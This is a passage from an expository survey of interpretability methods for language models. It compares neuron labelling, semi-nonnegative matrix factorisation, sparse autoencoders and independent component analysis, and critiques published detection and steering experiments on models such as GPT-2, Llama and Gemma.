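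Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons have the effect that their descriptions suggest. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If some neurons represent the year, then giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The researchers ran swaps like this for numbers, verbs, times and places. Choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better.

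A much simpler method did far better. It fixed the concept in advance and picked the neurons that were most active on examples of it and least active on other words. The comparison favours this method because the method measured activity on the same inputs as the test. Still, it shows that the network contained neurons with the right effect that the descriptions did not identify. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron was enough, which is further evidence against labelling neurons one at a time.

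According to Feldhus and Kopf, researchers now also test whether a language model can use a description to pick out the passages that activate a neuron, and whether artificially activating the neuron changes the output as the description predicts. They note that most automatic scores still measure correlation, and that the wording of a description depends heavily on the prompt and the model that writes it. Some newer methods produce several descriptions for each neuron to allow for multiple meanings.

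Free descriptions therefore remove only the assumption that the list is complete, and they add the assumption that the describing model can recognise and name the pattern. The usual method still labels one neuron at a time and still relies on whatever text the researcher collected, so neuron 221 would probably get a different description from each dataset. GPT-4 will also write a description for any neuron, including one with no pattern.

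### The case for a fixed list

The main advantage of a fixed concept is that it can turn out to be wrong. One of GPT-4's descriptions, "mentions of pizza and related food items", is hard to test because it's unclear whether a neuron that doesn't activate on spaghetti contradicts it. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". By contrast, "the hypothesis contains *sleeping*" is either true or false for every sentence pair, so anyone can check where the neuron's activations don't match it.

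Fixing the concept in advance also makes it possible to count the mismatches between neuron and concept. In the made-up example, the neuron is inactive on 80 of the 200 pairs with "sleeping" and active on 480 pairs without it. Huang and colleagues could only get such counts by first turning every description into a list of words, which amounts to fixing the concept, and they had to leave out sentences where the description was too vague to decide. They suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for explanations than English. Mu and Andreas make a similar argument for their formulas, which refer directly to labelled features of the data and come with an explicit score.

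A fixed target also lets researchers compare models or languages. When Antverg and Belinkov used their average-activation ranking to find neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and in French, the two top-100 lists shared 70 neurons, compared with 13 expected by chance. This comparison is meaningful because "number" has the same definition in both languages. If the neurons had been described separately for each language, researchers would first have to check whether the two descriptions meant the same thing.

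Wilam used the same prompts to follow each construct through OpenCoder's training. After about 4 billion tokens, removing a typical construct's carriers raised the model's loss only slightly more than removing random neurons did. This difference was about four times as large after 84 billion tokens and nearly seven times as large after 2 trillion. The model could already tell the constructs apart at 4 billion tokens, since a linear probe separated sets A and B with nearly 100% accuracy. The neurons took on most of their function later, but the probe's accuracy couldn't reflect this because it had almost no room to rise.

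## Finding features without a list of concepts

Other methods don't need a list of concepts. They look for patterns in the activations that recur across many inputs, and researchers name the patterns afterwards, if at all. The patterns usually involve groups of neurons, so these methods can work even if no single neuron has one clear meaning.

### Factorising the activations

Shafran and colleagues run a language model on some text and record the activations of one MLP layer. They arrange these in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to $A$:

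$$A\approx ZY,\qquad Y\ge 0$$

$Z$ has a row for each neuron and a column for each feature. $Y$ has a row for each feature and a column for each token. The activations on a token are therefore approximately a sum of the columns of $Z$, weighted by the entries in that token's column of $Y$. The researcher chooses the number of features.

The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) because only one of the two matrices can't contain negative numbers. A token can contain some of a feature or none, but not a negative amount. Earlier work on images found that constraints like this tend to split a picture into meaningful parts, such as eyes and noses. $Z$ has no such constraint, because many MLP activations are negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that the older technique, which keeps both matrices nonnegative, would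 require changing the activations first, which might distort them.

A researcher can read each feature in two ways. The feature's column in $Z$ shows which neurons belong to it and how strongly. Adding up their value vectors gives what the group contributes to the layer's output:

$$f_i=\sum_j z_{j,i}\,v_j$$

Here $z_{j,i}$ is the weight of neuron $j$ in feature $i$. The feature's row in $Y$ shows which tokens contain it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top tokens for one feature were all forms of the word "resonate". For another, they came from phrases about putting rules in place, such as "enacted curfews" and "establishing a coherent code".

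To find the two matrices, Shafran and colleagues fill them with random numbers and then repeat three steps:

1. Hold $Y$ fixed and calculate the $Z$ that gives the smallest squared error. This has an exact solution, $Z=AY^{\top}(YY^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable.
2. In each column of $Z$, keep the largest 1% of entries by size and set the rest to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves about 143 of the layer's 14,336 neurons in each feature.
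3. Hold $Z$ fixed and multiply each entry of $Y$ by a correction factor.

The correction factors come from the matrix

$$\sqrt{\frac{[Z^{\top}A]_+ + [Z^{\top}Z]_-\,Y}{[Z^{\top}A]_- + [Z^{\top}Z]_+\,Y}}$$

where $[X]_+$ keeps the positive entries of $X$, $[X]_-$ keeps the sizes of the negative ones, and the division and square root apply to each entry separately. A factor is never negative, so an entry of $Y$ that starts out positive can't become negative. If $ZY$ already equals $A$, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and $Y$ stays the same.

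### A case with three neurons

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the factorisation finds two features, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). The first is present on names of weekdays and the second on words from football reports.

| Token | Weight of (2, 1, 0) | Weight of (0, 1, −1) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday" in an email | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "goalkeeper" in a match report | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
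| "Sunday" in a match report | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

On "Sunday", for example, the activations are (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, −1) = (2, 2, −1). In matrix form, the whole table is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&2\\1&2&2\\0&-2&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Neuron 2 belongs to both features and is active on all three tokens. For this neuron, Mu and Andreas's method would score "weekday" and "football" at 2/3 each, and "weekday OR football" at 1. The disjunction describes the neuron correctly, but it combines two unrelated features that the factorisation separates.

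Neuron 3 is negative exactly when the text is about football, but it would get no label because it is never above zero and its binary mask is therefore empty. The factorisation includes it in the football feature with a weight of −1. To push the model towards football, a researcher would raise neuron 2 and lower neuron 3 by the same amount, which adds $v_2-v_3$ to the layer's output.

The table can also be factorised another way. The features (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1) reproduce it exactly, with weights of 1 and 1 for "Monday", 0 and 2 for "goalkeeper", and 1 and 2 for "Sunday". None of the weights is negative. But (0, 1, −1) is present on all three tokens, so the *feature* would need the label "weekday OR football".

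*Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) notes that many pairs of matrices can generally fit the same data, and gives conditions under which a related method recovers the true pair. These conditions assume that some true set of factors generated the data by addition, and nobody knows whether that holds for a language model. A preference for sparse weights would favour the original solution in the example, because it has four nonzero weights and the alternative has five. Shafran and colleagues instead apply their sparsity rule to the features, where both solutions have four nonzero entries, so the rule couldn't be used to choose between them.

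In their experiments, three ways of choosing the starting numbers gave features with similar average scores. This suggests that the choice among them has little effect on the features' average quality, but two runs with equal scores can still find different features.

### Sparse autoencoders

The most common alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of numbers, most of which are zero. For an activation vector $x$, a typical SAE computes a code $c=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_ex+b_e)$ and a reconstruction $\hat x=W_dc+b_d$. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what SAEs are good for, gives the standard training objective as minimising $\lVert\hat x-x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert c\rVert_1$. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total size of the numbers in the code,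 so a larger $\lambda$ pushes more of them to zero. Another version keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a feature, and the reconstruction is a sum of features with nonnegative weights plus a constant, much as in SNMF. But an SAE also learns to calculate the weights for new inputs, and it usually has more features than its input has dimensions. Researchers often train SAEs on the token vectors that pass between blocks, in which case the features are not groups of MLP neurons.

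### Detection and steering tests

Shafran and colleagues tested whether their features respond to a concept and whether they affect what the model writes. They compared SNMF with large public SAEs, SAEs they trained on the same small dataset, and a supervised method called difference-in-means. This method averages the activations for sentences with a concept and for sentences without it, then uses the difference between the two averages as the feature.

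In the detection test, GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the tokens that contained it most strongly. It then wrote five new sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. SNMF has no encoder for new text, so Shafran and colleagues measured how closely the activations in these sentences pointed in the feature's direction. The score is

$$S=\log\frac{\text{average similarity for fitting sentences}}{\text{average similarity for neutral sentences}}$$

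where each sentence counts with its most similar token. More than 75% of the SNMF features had a positive score. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average ranged from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.48 in the last. If these are natural logarithms, typical similarities were about 20 times as high for the fitting sentences in the first layer, but only 1.6 times as high in the last. SNMF did about as well as the public SAEs or better, and it beat the SAEs trained on the same data.

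The neutral sentences made the test fairly easy, because GPT-4o-mini was told to write them on a completely unrelated topic. A feature that responds to every expression of time would do well under the label "Mondays", since none of the neutral sentences would mention Tuesdays.

To test steering, Shafran and colleagues added a feature to the model's activations while it continued the words "I think that". They tried seven strengths in both directions, with eight continuations for each. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the feature's best setting.

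SNMF beat the SAEs in every layer. The abstract says that SNMF also beats difference-in-means, but the plots support only the weaker claim in the results section, that SNMF "often matches or exceeds" this supervised method. The scores were low. In the five Llama layers tested, SNMF averaged between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2, even with the best of 14 settings for each feature.

The comparison with difference-in-means may also favour SNMF, because it tested only concepts that SNMF or an SAE had already found, and difference-in-means had to learn them from sentences based on GPT-4o-mini's descriptions. The SAEs trained on the same data weren't a strong baseline. They had 100 features and only 200 sentences to learn from, and Shafran and colleagues describe training at this size as unstable.

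### Neurons shared by the days of the week

The three-neuron example has a real counterpart in GPT-2. Shafran and colleagues factorised the model's activations on 200 sentences about units of time and found a feature for each day of the week. These features shared many neurons, but each also had neurons of its own. The seven features shared few neurons with features for unrelated concepts.

They then amplified different groups of neurons in GPT-2 Large, again after the words "I think that", and measured the change in each day's logit, its score before the model converts scores into probabilities:

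| Amplified neurons | Change for that day | Changes for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the Monday feature | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Only in the Tuesday feature | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Only in the Wednesday feature | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Only in the Thursday feature | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Only in the Friday feature | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Only in the Saturday feature | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
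| Only in the Sunday feature | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared by all seven | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day | |

Raising a word's logit by 4.7 multiplies its odds by more than 100 relative to a word whose logit stays the same. Amplifying the shared neurons therefore makes every day much more likely, and a day's own neurons determine which day has the highest probability. The separation isn't perfect, because Thursday's neurons slightly promoted "Wednesday" and Saturday's promoted "Sunday". A label for the shared neurons built from single concepts would have to join all seven days with "or".

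This is direct evidence that the groups affect the output. But the experiment measured only the names of days, so the shared neurons might also promote "January" or "tomorrow", in which case "weekday" would be too narrow a name for them.

Shafran and colleagues tested the idea more widely by factorising the features into fewer, broader ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the words that a broad feature promoted most included 46% of the words that its narrow features promoted most, compared with 5% for random pairings. They take this as evidence that the hierarchy exists in the model and isn't a by-product of SNMF. However, the second factorisation approximates each narrow feature as a sum of broad ones, so related features resemble each other by construction, and the comparison with random pairings doesn't control for that.

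### Independent component analysis

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, borrowed a method from brain imaging. A scanner records activity at thousands of points in the brain, and researchers assume that each recording is a mixture of signals from several networks. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover these signals. It writes the recordings as

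$$X=MS$$

where the rows of $S$ are the source signals and $M$ contains the amount of each signal in each recording. ICA chooses the sources to be as statistically independent as possible, which means that knowing the value of one gives no information about the others. SNMF instead requires nonnegative weights, and its features may occur together as often as they like.

Liu and colleagues treated the outputs of a language model's MLP layers as the recordings. GPT-2 has 9,216 of these outputs, which are different from the intermediate units usually called neurons. For each source signal, they called the outputs with the largest weights in $M$ a functional network.

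They then set the outputs in ten such networks to zero. In GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned for each task, this affected less than 2% of the outputs:

| Task | Normal accuracy | 15% of outputs masked at random | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news article (AG News) | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Sentiment of a film review (SST-2) | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 87.5% | 85.7% | 68.1% |
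| Whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) | 79.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |

A few networks accounted for most of the drop in performance. On the news task, masking one network of 36 outputs lowered the score by 29 percentage points, while masking another with 72 lowered it by only 1.4. Six of the ten networks each changed the score by less than 2.5 points when masked alone.

The networks clearly matter, but the experiment doesn't show that they have particular functions. In the two larger models, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B, masking often reduced accuracy to zero. On SST-2, where guessing would be right about half the time, Qwen fell from 84.4% to 0%. The model had evidently stopped giving usable answers, which suggests general damage. Masking random outputs is also a weak comparison, because ICA with a threshold tends to pick outputs that vary a lot, and Liu and colleagues didn't mask other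 outputs that vary as much.

They also tried the reverse, keeping only the networks and masking everything else. As they split the activations into more networks, more outputs stayed unmasked and accuracy gradually recovered. They conclude that about 10% of the neurons are enough. For GPT-2, the share needed to come within 0.1 points of normal accuracy ranged from 8% on MRPC to 34% on QNLI.

If the networks are stable parts of a model, they should reappear on new text. Liu and colleagues computed ten template networks from many texts together, then ran ICA separately on 100 new texts from each of four sources: news, Wikipedia, mathematics and code. They counted a network as a match if its intersection over union with a template was above 0.2. Their counts add up to 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and only 19 in ChatGLM3-6B.

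Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few to separate them. They expect that using more components and longer texts would produce more matches, but they didn't test this. So far, they have good evidence for recurring networks in GPT-2 but almost none in the largest model they studied.

### Tests with a known target

When a researcher already knows what to look for, such as text about the Golden Gate Bridge, is it better to search a ready-made set of features or to train a detector for the concept?

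Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two options in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from the labels of an existing set of SAE features, so each concept had a feature whose label matched it. For each concept, they had GPT-4o-mini write 72 training texts that expressed it, and paired these with 72 ordinary texts. The detection test included harder negative examples, in which a word related to the concept appeared in a different sense. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instructions and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

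| Method | Labelled examples | Detection (AUROC, 0.5 = guessing) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | Yes | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
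| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | Yes | 0.914 | – |

The SAE features did poorly when Wu and colleagues chose them by their labels, but most of the gap disappeared when they used labelled examples to choose instead. The SAE usually contained a feature that could detect the concept, but choosing by label picked the wrong one. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels partly explain the low scores. Counting words also scored well, which suggests that the detection test wasn't very demanding.

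The feature chosen with labelled examples detected the concept much more reliably but steered slightly worse. The linear probe, which was also trained on labels, was one of the best detectors and one of the worst at steering. Choosing directions by co-occurrence gives different results from choosing them by effect, as it did with neurons, and supervision doesn't remove this difference.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, which reports that SAEs come close to LoRA on the same benchmark if a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. That would be a large improvement on 0.165, although prompting scored well above LoRA in the original comparison. The improved SAE method uses labels, so it is no longer purely unsupervised.

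Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, focused on detection, using 113 existing datasets and mainly Gemma-2-9B. The tasks included telling whether a named athlete plays basketball and whether a tweet expresses happiness. For their SAE probes, they picked the features (usually 16 or 128) whose average value differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear classifier on them. The baselines used the raw activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

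With enough methods and datasets, some SAE probe is bound to perform best somewhere by luck. To avoid counting such wins, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, as a practitioner would, then measured its performance on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. An SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test result.

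They had expected SAEs to help most in harder conditions, where a few clearly separated concepts might be easier to learn from than thousands of tangled activations. So they reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. None of these changes gave the SAE probes a meaningful advantage. The SAE probes also generalised less well to test data that differed from the training data. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 after translation into French, where the phrase didn't activate it at all.

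An earlier study by Anthropic researchers reported a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by combining features across all the tokens in a text instead of using only the last one. The SAE probes then outperformed the baseline on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But when the baseline could also combine information across tokens, that figure fell to 8.7%.

These tests measure detection and steering, so they provide little evidence about where a model stores a fact. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger, who found that SAE features were worse than single neurons at separating geographical facts in GPT-2 small. These results therefore provide no evidence that an SAE would be a better starting point than Dai and colleagues' search if the target is Ireland's capital.

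### Tests with an unknown target

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but think the studies tested the wrong task. In both studies, the researchers chose a concept before trying to detect or promote it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when the concept is the answer to a question, such as "Which properties of a headline make people click on it?" The answer might be surprise, a familiar concept. It counts as unknown because the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the one that mattered.

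They also explain why supervised methods should outperform SAEs when the concept is known. An SAE computes its reconstruction from the activations, so the reconstruction can't contain information that the activations lack, and it usually loses some. A probe on the raw activations therefore has at least as much information to use. Prompting is good at steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

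Their main evidence comes from a 2025 study led by Movva, one of the position paper's own authors, on data such as headlines and how many people clicked on them. It had three steps:

1. Train an SAE on numerical representations of the texts.
2. Select the features that best predict the number of clicks.
3. Ask a language model to describe those features, and treat each description as a hypothesis about what attracts readers.

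This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly, using topic models, or skipping the SAE and selecting from the original representations. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful.

In a second example, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used close relatives of SAEs to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, two features were active: one for words that rhyme with "it" and one for "rabbit", the word that later ended the line. This suggests that the model plans the rhyme in advance, and interventions on the features supported this interpretation. A researcher working from a list of concepts would have found the "rabbit" feature only by thinking to include "rabbit" in the list.

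Peng and colleagues also point out that a feature doesn't have to be reliable to be useful for discovery. Once a feature has led researchers to suspect that surprising headlines get more clicks, they can label headlines for surprise and test the idea without the SAE. The hypothesis could be right even if the feature missed half of the surprising headlines, though such a feature would be a poor detector of surprise.

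This is a convincing reason to judge the two tasks separately, but it doesn't show that discovery requires an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to study a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One feature that separated the two groups responded mostly to full stops, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Nobody had this concept in mind beforehand, so it is the kind of discovery that Peng and colleagues describe. But Kantamneni and colleagues then applied an ordinary logistic regression to a large body of text, looked at the tokens with the highest scores, and found the same pattern.

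They suggest that SAEs have one theoretical advantage, because an SAE can separate several patterns while a single classifier reveals only one broad pattern. They also found one practical case, in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A single SAE feature did better than logistic regression on sentences that the dataset had mislabelled, although the two were about equally accurate overall.

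The headline study also relied on labels. Its SAE produced candidate concepts without supervision, but the researchers chose which ones to examine using a known outcome, the clicks, just as Dai and colleagues choose neurons using a known answer.

### What the researcher still decides

Removing the list of concepts leaves several other choices, and each can change the features that a method finds.

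The first is the text. An SAE trained on news headlines found features for protests, cats and Hollywood, while one trained on speeches in the US Congress found features for tax relief and North Dakota. Shafran and colleagues contrast SNMF with targeted searches like those of Mu and Andreas and of Dai and colleagues, yet the text in their own main experiments was built from a list. It consisted of 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini had written to express 20 concepts from an online catalogue. SNMF was not given the labels, and it also found concepts outside the 20.

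*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) deliberately uses SNMF, a method for discovering features, to search for a predefined concept. To remove the concept from a model, it runs SNMF on texts about the concept together with neutral texts, picks out the features specific to the concept, and edits the MLP weights to erase them.

The number of features determines how finely the method divides concepts. When Shafran and colleagues reduced the number for their texts about time, the features for separate days merged into groups such as the weekend, and then into a single feature for days of the week. Conversely, one SAE feature often splits into several as the SAE grows. Whether a model "has a feature for Saturday" therefore depends partly on the number of features chosen. Between 100 and 400 features, the detection scores usually improved as the number increased, but in one layer of Gemma-2-2B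 they got worse.

SNMF's behaviour with many thousands of features is largely unknown. Shafran and colleagues used at most 500. *DUNE* (2026) fitted SNMF as a baseline with eight times as many features as the layer has dimensions, but GPU memory limited the data to 400,000 tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes SNMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations and notes that large comparisons remain limited.

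Sparsity is another setting with no obviously correct value. Shafran and colleagues kept 1% of the neurons in each feature for Llama and Gemma, but 5% for GPT-2 because its layers are smaller. They say 1% was the best of three values for Llama in both tests. It was the best for steering, but 10% scored slightly higher in the detection test in four of the six layers. *DUNE* applied its sparsity penalty to the weights in $Y$ instead of to the features, and chose the setting by giving equal importance to sparsity and reconstruction. For SAEs, Kantamneni and colleagues got better probes from less sparse codes, and Jørgensen and Hansen report that high sparsity may not be needed for steering, contrary to an earlier study.

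Finally, a person or a program has to name the features. One SAE feature in Gemma-2-9B identified examples connected with Italy almost perfectly (AUROC 0.989), but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A person searching the descriptions for Italy would not have found it. Kantamneni and colleagues found it because they had a dataset with the Italian examples already labelled.
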